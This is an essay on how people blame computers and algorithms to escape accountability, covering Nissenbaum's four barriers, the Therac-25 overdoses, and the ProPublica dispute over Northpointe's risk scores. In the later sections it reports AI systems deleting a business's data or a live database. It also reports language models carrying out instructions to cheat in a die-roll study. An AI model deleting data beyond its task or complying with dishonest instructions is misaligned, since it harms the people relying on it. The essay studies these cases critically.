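# The computer as scapegoat: blaming algorithms for human decisions

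## Accountability and the four barriers to it

Scapegoating the computer means blaming a computer system for a harm so that nobody asks the people behind it to answer for the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum counted this among four barriers to accountability in a computerized society in *Computing and Accountability* (1994), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. She gives the everyday examples of a bank clerk who blames the computer for an error and a ticket agent who blames it for a lost booking.

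A program probably did post the wrong figure, as the clerk says. But a customer who accepts that explanation has no one left to ask why the error happened or who will stop it happening again. This loss is more serious when the decision is more important. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of a loan applicant. An applicant who disagrees with a human adviser can go to a regulator and hold the adviser and the institution to account. An applicant facing a computer system probably can't even ask for its reasons, and with machine learning, where software derives its rules from data, specialists may be unable to supply them either.

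Nissenbaum illustrates accountability with a classroom example. A teacher demands to know who shot the spitball that hit her ear, and a boy in the back row raises his hand. Nobody knows yet whether he was aiming at her or whether his friends put him up to it, but he has taken the most important first step by coming forward. The person accountable for a harm must answer for it, which means explaining it, facing judgement and possibly facing a sanction.

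Nissenbaum's reasons for caring about accountability are largely practical. People who expect to answer for a harm have the strongest motive to prevent it. When nobody has to answer for a computer failure, she argues, people come to treat it like a hurricane, pitying the victims but demanding nothing of anyone. She extended the argument in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisited it for machine learning.

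### Blame and liability

This view of accountability is based on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, in which a person is blameworthy for a harm when two conditions hold. The causal condition is that something the person did, or failed to do, caused the harm or was a significant factor in it. Someone who acts on another person's orders can still meet this condition. The fault condition is that the person intended the harm or was reckless or negligent. A person is negligent if they fail to take precautions that they could have taken and that any reasonable person would have taken in their place.

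Nissenbaum's example of fault without intent is Robert Morris, whose Internet worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, did widespread damage because of a bug in his code. Few people accepted his lack of intent as an excuse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) raises the question of whether such a programmer was negligent if worms were so new that nobody could predict how fast one would spread. Reasonable care depends on what people in the field already know, and in computing that knowledge changes quickly.

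Blame is also different from liability, the legal duty to compensate a victim. Liability can exist without blame. For example, parents pay for damage their children do. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, a dairy pays for illness from spoiled milk, and a circus pays when its tiger escapes, however careful either was.

Nissenbaum insists on distinguishing accountability from liability because they work differently when several parties are at fault. Compensation is based on the victim's loss, which is a fixed sum. If three firms share it, each pays less, and if one rich firm pays all of it, the others owe nothing. Accountability is based on what each person did. If three people's carelessness together killed a patient, each may be fully accountable, and naming one of them doesn't excuse the others. She compares this to a murder case in which the court treated three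 accused as equals, although it was almost certain which of them had pulled the trigger.

Her other illustration is the Ford Pinto. Ford executives weighed the cost of improving the car's design against the value of the lives and injuries at stake, and Nissenbaum holds that they would "surely" have decided otherwise if they had been thinking about accountability. Her distinction between liability and accountability doesn't depend on that guess about the executives' minds, since a company can pay every claim in full without ever explaining its decisions.

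### The four barriers

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is accountable for a harm when many people contributed to it. Teams write software inside organisations, reuse modules from older systems, and install the result in machines that other companies built. The person whose act led directly to the harm is often not the one who made the decisive choice, and so may not be the one at fault. Nissenbaum compares this to a political leader who follows a trusted adviser's bad advice. The problem is older than computing and also occurs in governments and armies.

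"Bugs" make it harder to judge who is at fault. Nissenbaum uses the word broadly, for errors of modelling and design as well as coding. Programmers rightly say that any large program contains bugs, but people infer that nobody could have prevented a particular one, which does not follow. She contrasts two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows bridge fell although its builders had followed the best specifications of the day, and analysts tend to agree that nobody was to blame. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite known limitations in its O-ring seals. If people treat every bug like the Tacoma Narrows collapse, they will overlook failures for which someone was to blame. In the 1996 version, as Cooper and colleagues quote it, such failures pass as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

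Blaming the computer sounds reasonable because it is usually the most direct cause and does work that accountable people used to do. The computer becomes a scapegoat when people accept this explanation and stop looking for others. In 1994 Nissenbaum wrote that the role and responsibility of human agents "may be underestimated" as a result. Cooper and colleagues quote her 1996 wording, which says they "tend to be underestimated". She gave no figures in the 1994 article for how often this happens.

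Ownership without liability is the most direct of the four barriers. Owners are normally accountable if a branch falls from their tree onto someone or their pet Doberman escapes and bites a passer-by, partly because they are usually best placed to control their property. Software producers claimed the rights of owners but disclaimed the duties. Under an Apple licence that Nissenbaum quotes, the purchaser took on "the entire risk as to its quality and performance". Apple also excluded damages for defects, even if someone had warned the company that such damages were possible. According to Cooper and colleagues, similar disclaimers have since spread to the click-through licences and terms of service of websites, mobile apps and connected devices.

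### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 is the standard example of the barriers of many hands and bugs. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the machine to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. Most of what is known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which drew on lawsuits and regulators' files.

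On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading that showed the patient had received far too little radiation. She was used to the machine's interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed. By then the patient was trying to get off the table, but she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations of the accident suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. He died five months after the accident. The same sequence had by then killed a second man, who received his overdose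 three weeks after the first patient while being treated for skin cancer on his face.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which depended on typing speed. According to Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, if the operator corrected the prescription quickly, one part of the program could set the beam's operating parameters from the original entry while another positioned the equipment for the corrected one. The software apparently never checked that the two matched.

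A software bug did cause the deaths in Tyler, but the same bug was present in an earlier model, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started on the machine, and he traced this to the odd ways they edited the settings. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. People at AECL decided not to duplicate all of those hardware safeguards on the Therac-25 and to rely on software instead, which is why the same bug could kill patients on the newer machine.

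Leveson and Turner found that AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out residual software errors. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification for the number. In February 1986, AECL's technical support supervisor wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that no malfunction of the machine could have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL had received notice of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July. The company was defending its computer rather than blaming it, but the effect on the patient was much the same, because in both cases no one accepts responsibility.

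Nissenbaum treats the Therac-25 case as an example of the problem of many hands. The technicians who operated the machine were the most direct cause of the overdoses, but the evidence of fault points mainly to engineering, testing and the slow response of the manufacturer, AECL, with some negligence at two of the hospitals. No individual was both an obvious cause and the decision maker. A single person wrote the machine's software over several years, which complicates this reading. In one lawsuit, the lawyers could get no information about the programmer from AECL, and the parties settled before the programmer testified. Many people made the decisions around the code, but thin records and private settlements also made responsibility hard to trace.

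She also criticises the investigators, Leveson and Turner, who called the events accidents and said that they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else. Nissenbaum takes this as unwillingness to ask who was accountable. Leveson and Turner held back because they think that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake, and that fear of liability helps keep the details of engineering failures secret. They also objected to letting the computer take the blame, complaining that most earlier accounts of the accidents had "blamed them on a software error and stopped there". They add that fixing each flaw as it turned up had not made the machine safe. Nissenbaum agrees with them on this, but they disagree about whether an investigator who has found inadequate testing should also say who ought to answer for it.

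Engineers still rely on software for safety in place of hardware backups, the design choice behind the Therac-25 deaths. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a retrospective on the case, Leveson wrote that where engineers do use hardware backups, software often controls those as well.

### Answering to someone

Nissenbaum's analysis concentrates on the person who must answer for an action. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens also considers who can demand the answer and punish the person giving it. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether a given official or agency is accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

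The relationship has three stages. First, the actor is obliged to inform the forum about its conduct, which after a failure usually means explaining and justifying it. The forum can then question the actor. Finally, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none are imposed, because without it the actor is just volunteering information. He denies that transparency amounts to accountability for the same reason, since publishing records does not oblige anyone to defend them before a particular forum.

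The bank customer's exchange with the clerk only slightly resembles accountability. The customer can ask a question, but the clerk probably can't explain the system, and nothing happens to anyone if the answer is poor. The Yakima hospital was in a similar position when AECL sent it two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, was a forum in the full sense. According to Leveson and Turner's timeline, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, kept asking for more than AECL's repair plan contained, and in February 1987 had AECL tell customers not to use the machine for routine therapy. AECL sent the fifth and final version of the plan that July.

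Cooper and colleagues draw on Bovens for four questions that must be settled for accountability to work: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The last concerns what the actor owes the forum, such as an explanation or a response to challenges. The older analysis of blame helps answer these questions. Someone who is to blame for a harm is almost always an accountable actor, and someone who suffers the harm almost always belongs in the forum. Neither condition is necessary, so a company officer may have to answer for an engineer's mistake, and a regulator may seek answers on behalf of patients.

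Cooper and colleagues somewhat blur accountability with liability. They include the ability to pay among the grounds for choosing an accountable actor, whereas the 1994 article treated it as a reason for making someone liable, and a firm that can pay is not necessarily the one that can explain what happened.

### Does accountability mean punishment?

Shay David (2004), in *Opening the sources of accountability*, accepts the four barriers but objects to the idea of accountability behind them. David prefers to understand accountability "less as punishability and more as a culture" of preventing harm. On this view, the useful questions after a failure are what people did to prevent it and what they can learn from it. David's model is open-source software, whose code anyone may read and whose developers keep a record of every change. Contributors take care because their standing among their peers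 depends on it.

David divides bugs into two classes. In the first, everybody knows what the program should do, but it fails to do it, for example because it runs out of memory or loops forever. In the second, the designers' model of the world is missing something, as when an American missile warning system mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. David would expect much more accountability for the first class, which is preventable, than for the second, because designers who had to anticipate every such gap would never finish anything. For a similar reason, David rejects Nissenbaum's proposal of strict liability for software but accepts her call for a professional standard of care.

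Nissenbaum anticipated some of this in 1994, when she wrote that restoring accountability does not imply "an obsession with pinning the blame on someone" or a demand for punishment no matter what. She asks for a presumption that someone is accountable unless careful investigation shows that the malfunction was no one's fault. She too values accountability largely because it prevents harm, so the two positions are closer than the word "punishability" suggests.

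They still disagree about what happens when prevention fails. David concedes that in an open-source world "we lose 'punishability' in its traditional sense and gain transparency", and that some open-source licences disclaim all warranties. By Bovens's test that is a poor trade, unless loss of reputation counts as a consequence. It can, but other developers impose that loss, and an injured patient is not usually among them. The Tyler bug belongs in David's preventable class, since it was always clear what the machine should do when an operator corrected a typing error. Open code might have let Hager find the bug sooner, but it would not have obliged AECL to tell the hospital in Yakima about the patient in Ontario.

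## Why people blame computers, and whether it is a mistake

When a bank clerk blames the computer, the customer often has sensible reasons to believe the clerk. Nissenbaum (1994, reprinted in Weckert's 2007 anthology *Computer Ethics*) sets out those reasons and explains why they are not good enough.

Computers stand between people's actions and their effects. A clerk enters a figure, a program processes it, and the customer sees only the result. The computer is therefore often the nearest cause of a harm, which meets the causal condition for blame. But being the nearest cause is different from being at fault, which is why a murderer is still to blame even though the bullet caused the death more directly.

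In a 2001 article in the same anthology, the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn gives the example of a programmer who wrote software to move a large X-ray device up and down a pole. The software worked accurately in tests. After the hospital installed it, a technician told a patient to get off the table and then set the device to table height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed the patient to death. The software had carried out the technician's command correctly. Gotterbarn argues that a programmer who had thought about the people using the device might have required an extra confirmation before it came down that far. Someone who looked only at the nearest cause of the death would miss this possibility.

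Nearness can't be the whole explanation, because people don't blame bullets. Nissenbaum adds that computers do work that people in positions of responsibility used to do, such as calculating, deciding and remembering. She thinks this is partly why people attribute intentions and preferences to computers. If a doctor prescribes the wrong antibiotic and the patient dies, the doctor must answer for it. If a hospital gives the doctor's task to MYCIN, an early program that advised on infections, it seems natural to blame the program instead. But a program can't answer for anything, so nobody is accountable unless someone else takes over the doctor's accountability.

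Nissenbaum distinguishes three cases. Sometimes a person who blames the computer is shirking responsibility. Sometimes the person is honestly perplexed, as when an airline's reservation system fails and nobody at the desk knows who is responsible for it. And sometimes a machine has taken over a role from a person who used to answer for mistakes. In that case, Nissenbaum wants institutions to name other people who will answer for them.

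Blaming the computer can be honest or evasive, depending on what the speaker knows. In the summer of 1991, a major telephone outage hit the United States after somebody changed three lines in a signalling program several million lines long. Gotterbarn reports that nobody tested the change because it seemed insignificant. A customer who called this a computer error would have been making a reasonable guess, but a manager who knew about the untested change would have been avoiding responsibility by saying the same thing.

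Nissenbaum also insists that people must settle who is accountable without waiting to learn whether computers really decide, intend or think. Philosophers may never resolve that question, and a hospital that replaces a doctor's judgement with a program needs someone accountable for the program's errors from the first day it is used.

### What people mean when they blame a computer

Nissenbaum's account of why people blame computers is partly psychological, and researchers soon began to test it. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) investigated whether people who blame a computer mean it literally. They interviewed 29 computer science undergraduates at a leading Californian research university for an hour and a half each.

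The students considered two scenarios. In one, a computer error gives a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a computer error gets a qualified job applicant rejected. Friedman and Millett varied how much a human was involved. In different versions, the system ran entirely by itself, someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly) operated it, or someone with both (such as the attending physician) oversaw it.

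Most of the students (83%) credited computers with some kind of agency. More thought that computers could make decisions (79%) than have intentions (45%), and 41% thought both. Every student who said that computers make decisions also said that those decisions differ from human ones. Nearly all the students, whether or not they thought computers could make decisions, based their answer on the fact that computers follow fixed rules. One described a computer's choice as "a decision but not an open-ended one", while another thought that whoever had written the program made the real decision. The students who believed that computers have intentions gave only vague reasons.

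Far fewer students blamed the computer. On average 21% did so consistently, which is about six people, and the figure did not differ significantly between the two scenarios or with the level of human involvement. Their reasons are more revealing than the percentage:

| Judgement | Computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for blaming | It took part in the events that led to the harm (96%) | They failed to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence (80%) |
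| Reasons for not blaming | It lacks the kind of agency that blame requires (97%) | They did their job adequately (55%) or deferred to an authority (41%) |

This is very close to the mistake Nissenbaum describes. When students blamed the computer, they meant that it had caused the harm, but when they blamed people, they meant that those people were at fault. The interviews give less support to her idea that people blame computers because they think computers have intentions and other mental properties. About 24 students attributed some agency to computers, and at least three-quarters of those students did not consistently blame computers.

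All 29 students were men, because too few women had enrolled in the subject for Friedman and Millett to interview equal numbers. The students also knew more than most people about how programs work. Friedman and Millett do not report whether the students who blamed the computer blamed the people involved less. A student could reasonably blame both, and then the computer would not be a scapegoat.

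### Whether a machine protects the people behind it

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply in 2017 after its main domestic competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's Federal Cartel Office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether hiding behind an algorithm works.

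Their 149 participants, at a German university, solved logic puzzles that determined a bonus for somebody else. Each could rely on their own answers or delegate the task, some to another participant and the rest to an algorithm with the same error rate as the participants. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to 40 units (four euros), depending on the decision maker's choice and its outcome.

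Delegating to a human gave people no real protection when the answer was wrong. They received 8.3 units on average, compared with 7.3 for people who had failed by themselves. People who delegated to the algorithm and got a wrong answer received 13.0 units, compared with 8.5 for failing by themselves, a difference of about 44 cents.

This is fairly weak evidence. The gap for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues tested each gap separately instead of testing whether one was larger than the other. Participants do not seem to have expected any protection, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm (56%) than to a human (46%). The result does fit the idea, which Feier and colleagues attribute to Bigman and colleagues (2020), that discrimination by an algorithm provokes less moral outrage than discrimination by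 a person.

Other experiments have found the opposite when a person works alongside the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. They read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which member had caused it. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves.

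Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by how much autonomy people think each team member has. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as the one who could have chosen differently. The effect did not depend on how much of a mind participants thought the AI had. The researchers did not preregister the studies (commit in advance to a plan of analysis), and every scenario was about bank loans, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

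Advice from a machine also seems to be a worse excuse than advice from a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), 633 participants could spend points to punish decision makers who had received advice. They considered a decision maker less responsible for following a human's advice than for following an AI's, but they did not punish the decision maker any less. A change in what people say about responsibility may therefore not change how they act.

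*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people blame the nearest cause. In one pair of stories, either a human told an AI to make money or an AI told a human to, and the one instructed decided independently to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the hacker in both cases. This is consistent with Nissenbaum's view, but because the hacker had also made the decision to hack, participants may have been responding to fault rather than nearness.

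The best evidence of scapegoating comes from a study of mock jurors. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four harms involving generative AI, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

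The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Jurors who saw the AI simply as the company's instrument should have given the company the AI's whole share. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of that share went to the victim or the user. Everyone's percentage tends to rise when one party drops out, which explains part of this. But in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase. One juror had originally given the company 40% and the victim 10%. Without the AI, the juror lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%.

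Another juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and didn't want to blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". This is almost exactly the mistake about the bullet. Jurors also blamed the AI most often in the two cases the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm (40% and 37% of judgements, compared with 16% and 10% in the others).

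As in the 1995 interviews, seeing a mind in the machine did little to explain why people blamed it. Jurors who thought of the AI systems they use every day as having more agency or feeling were only slightly more likely to blame the AI, and the correlations, of about 0.1, could be due to chance. One important gap in the study is that every juror was given a list of possible culprits that included the AI, so Nguyen and colleagues cannot say how much fault the company would have received otherwise.

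These experiments do not support a general rule that people excuse humans whenever a machine is involved. People seem to escape more blame when they hand a task over to a machine than when they work beside one, although none of the experiments compared the two directly. Nissenbaum's 1994 claim that people "may" underestimate the human role fits this evidence better than her later claim that they tend to.

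### Deniability before the harm

A person can also use a machine to prepare an excuse in advance. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75% were honest when they had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

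The dial let people benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. Köbis and colleagues measured dishonesty, not blame, so their results don't show that anyone would have accepted the excuse. But the results do suggest that some of Nissenbaum's shirkers may have chosen a vague instruction in advance because it would leave them with less to answer for, rather than improvising an excuse after something went wrong.

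Machines also followed instructions to cheat more often than people did. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. Language models such as GPT-4 carried out instructions to cheat fully in the large majority of cases, whereas about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. An employer who replaces an employee with a machine may therefore lose someone who would have objected to cheating.

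### Giving the computer some of the responsibility

Nissenbaum thinks that when a machine takes over a human role, other humans must become accountable for it. The philosopher John Snapper questioned this nearly a decade before her article, asking whether lawmakers would be wise to hold a machine "legally liable for harm" (quoted in Bruce Sesnovich's 1986 review, *Computer Ethics*).

Snapper had something like malpractice insurance in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A court could find a computer responsible in civil law, though not in criminal law, and the insurance would pay the compensation. Premiums would rise as a system caused more harm, giving whoever paid them a reason to improve the system. In *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care* (2009), Snapper applied a similar idea to medicine, arguing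 that doctors would make better use of helpful machines if responsibility for errors were spread more widely.

This would help victims, and the rising premiums would achieve some of what Nissenbaum wants from accountability. But the scheme provides liability, not accountability, and the people paying the premiums could treat the harm as a running cost, much as Ford's executives did with the Pinto. Under Nissenbaum's own proposal of strict liability, it would at least be clear that the producer owes the money.

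William Bechtel, writing in the same 1985 journal issue as Snapper, went further and suggested that computers might one day bear moral responsibility. He had in mind machines that could "adapt their responses" to their environment, as many AI systems now do. Even if Bechtel were right, the people behind such a machine would still have to answer for their own part. On Nissenbaum's view, holding the machine accountable would not make anyone else less accountable.

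### Whether there is sometimes nobody to blame

In 2004, Andreas Matthias made an argument that challenges Nissenbaum's presumption that someone is accountable unless a careful investigation shows otherwise. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person had some control over what happened, could have foreseen it and acted freely. As computers become more complex, people have less direct control over what the machines do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthias concludes that it is becoming less reasonable to hold humans responsible for what computers do, and calls this a responsibility gap. If this is right, a growing number of careful investigations will find no one to blame.

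Some philosophers reply that people can be responsible for a failure even when responsibility is hard to trace, because many of those involved could have acted differently. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an automated system for tracking and targeting aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that its more sophisticated system had given its crew information they lacked. The system influenced what everyone did, but the captains still chose to defer when they could have objected.

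The *Vincennes* case doesn't fully answer Matthias, whose argument is strongest for machines whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Even then, somebody decided to use the machine. If they knew they couldn't predict what it would do and still used it where it could hurt people, that decision may have been reckless. So someone is responsible in many of these cases, but probably not in all. A company might test a system as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask and still be surprised, as the builders of the Tacoma Narrows bridge were.

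In such a case Matthias may be right that nobody is blameworthy. Somebody can still be accountable, because a company may have to explain its tests and defend its decision to a regulator even if it did nothing wrong. Nissenbaum's presumption needs a small correction, because somebody has to answer the investigators' questions before they can conclude that a malfunction was no one's fault.

Having too many candidates for responsibility can be as much of a problem as having too few. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Kiener (2025) on "responsibility abundance", in which several people or systems might be responsible and nobody can say clearly how much belongs to each. This is closer to Nissenbaum's problem of many hands than to a gap in which nobody is responsible, and it gives people just as good an opportunity to avoid responsibility.

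### Whether computers are easier to hold accountable

Nissenbaum assumes that accountability is at risk when a machine takes over a human role, but Andy Masley thinks the opposite. His *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* responds to a popular image from an old IBM presentation, which states that a computer can never be held accountable. Masley accepts that nobody can punish a computer socially, but argues that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour. The owners of a computer can watch everything it does, reprogram it when it goes wrong and scrap it if that fails, all of which would be monstrous to do to a person.

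Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo cars do, and many of those drivers leave before anyone can identify them. A Waymo car has the company's name on its side, and the company has strong reasons to avoid bad publicity.

This is a good argument for driverless cars, and Nissenbaum, who values accountability largely because it prevents harm, should welcome a machine that its owners can correct so thoroughly. But in this example the public is holding the company to account, and the car only makes the company easier to find. Many automated decisions are much less visible than a car accident. The essay on the Blog of the APA points out that a rejected loan applicant may not know whom to petition, and asks "what good would it do to direct one's blame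 at a computer?" The applicant also can't add a relevant fact if the system can't receive it. A bank can reprogram its software whenever it likes, but that does little for an applicant who can't make the bank do so.

Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but thinks "it's very hard to do that in general". It was easy, though, with the juror who excused a company because its AI system, not the company, had deleted the data.

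## Excuses that machine learning adds

That juror treated the AI system as an agent, something that acts for itself. Cooper and colleagues list this as one of four ways people blame a machine learning system. People also talk of "accountable algorithms", point to mathematical guarantees, or attribute a harm to randomness, each of which leaves out a choice that somebody made.

### Agents and "accountable algorithms"

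Developers and commentators call AI decision systems intelligent, which implies that the systems are independent actors and can deserve blame. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles. A company that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" may mean only the engineering sense, but its listeners may hear the philosophical one and stop asking questions. If an AI agent deletes a live database, people gave it permission to delete things, designed its training and approved its use.

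A trained system can make a particular mistake that nobody chose, so Medsker and Virmani slightly overstate their case when they trace everything a system seems to decide to objectives and limits that people chose. But somebody did choose the system's permissions, and a system without access to a database can't delete it, whatever it has learned.

Treating software as a colleague also seems to make people check its work less carefully. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,200 managers. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, they all assessed the same document, which contained several errors. Some believed that a human employee had written it, some an AI tool, and some a named AI "employee". Managers who thought they were reading an AI employee's work found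 18% fewer errors. They also held individuals less accountable (by 9 percentage points) and the AI more accountable (by 8 points). PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that one participant's colleagues would say "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI system called Kevin.

Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because only developers, owners and operators can be accountable. They also think the phrase narrows what people examine. Studies of fairness in bail decisions, for example, have concentrated on the algorithm that advises the judge and missed inequities in the rest of the system, including those caused by how people use the advice. The objection to the phrase is the weakest of their four points. A misleading phrase doesn't excuse anyone by itself, and most people who use this one probably mean that somebody should be accountable for the algorithm.

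The wording matters more in a law. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that rules written as though AI agents decide or understand things will place accountability on a subject that doesn't exist. It also recommends that regulators ignore an agent's own account of its reasons and rely on records the surrounding software makes at the time. Those records would be better evidence, but a person would still have to answer questions about them.

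### Performing as promised

A developer can sometimes show that a system makes errors no more often than a stated rate. People may then treat the rate as a fixed property of the system, although it results from human decisions. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate both in testing and in use. If it misses a patient's cancer, its engineers can reply that it is performing as expected. That may be true of the system as a whole, but it does not address the error in that patient's case.

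The 94% figure also doesn't show what kinds of errors the detector makes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and that the detector scores each patient and flags everyone above a threshold that somebody has set.

| Setting | Missed cancers | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | 500 | 94% |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 900 | 90.8% |
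| Flag nobody | 500 | 0 | 95% |

Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. By that measure the best detector is the one that flags nobody and finds no tumours. The lower threshold finds 80 more cancers and causes 400 more false alarms, or five for each extra cancer found. The original threshold is therefore better only if missing a cancer is less than five times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to believe if a false alarm leads to a second scan, but more plausible if it leads to risky surgery. Whoever set the threshold made this judgement, perhaps without noticing.

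Cooper and colleagues also observe that a developer can alternate between two excuses. If a patient doesn't accept the detector's overall accuracy as a reason for a missed cancer, the developer can call the miss a bug. If the patient rejects that too, the developer can go back to saying that the detector makes no more errors than its specification allows. And if accuracy falls well below 94% in use, the developer can also call that a bug, even if the real cause is negligence or patients who differ from those in the training data. A hospital could make this harder by having the developer write down, before anyone uses the detector, which errors will count as faults.

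Developers can also blame randomness. They usually shuffle a model's training examples, and the same model trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the order made a surprisingly large difference to a tumour-detection model. If such a model misses a patient's tumour, its developer might blame chance. Chance may well be why one version missed it, but the developer decided how many versions to train, how to compare them and which one to release. A doctor would probably want to know if several versions disagree about a patient.

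### Northpointe's risk scores

Northpointe sold software that judges use to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software's scores were biased against Black defendants. According to Cooper and colleagues, Northpointe blamed the bias on mathematical definitions of fairness being incompatible, and cited one measure that showed no bias as evidence that it was blameless.

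ProPublica compared the risk scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among both Black and white defendants, about 60% of those the software rated as higher risk were arrested again. But among defendants who were not arrested again, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk.

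Both findings can be true because the two groups had different rates of rearrest, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Out of every 100 Black defendants, the software rated 59 as higher risk. If 40% of those ratings were wrong, it wrongly rated about 24 of the 49 who were not arrested again. Out of every 100 white defendants, it rated 35 as higher risk, and at the same 40% it wrongly rated about 14 of the 61 who were not arrested again. (The share for Black defendants comes out slightly above 45% because the 60% is rounded.) When rearrest rates differ like this, no imperfect tool can give both groups the same rates of both kinds of error and also make a higher-risk rating equally reliable for each.

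Cooper and colleagues are right that Northpointe relied on a favourable measure and a mathematical argument, but wrong that it blamed the mathematics for a bias. Northpointe denied that there was any bias and defended its computer, as the manufacturer of the Therac-25 had. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding, accuses ProPublica of statistical errors, including a failure to allow for different rates of reoffending, and maintains that Northpointe's scales are equally accurate for both groups. In a longer paper, which ProPublica quotes, the company called the disparity "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ.

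ProPublica answered that the difference in reoffending did not fully explain the difference in scores. After it controlled for reoffending, criminal history, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Northpointe considers the regression models behind such results misspecified.

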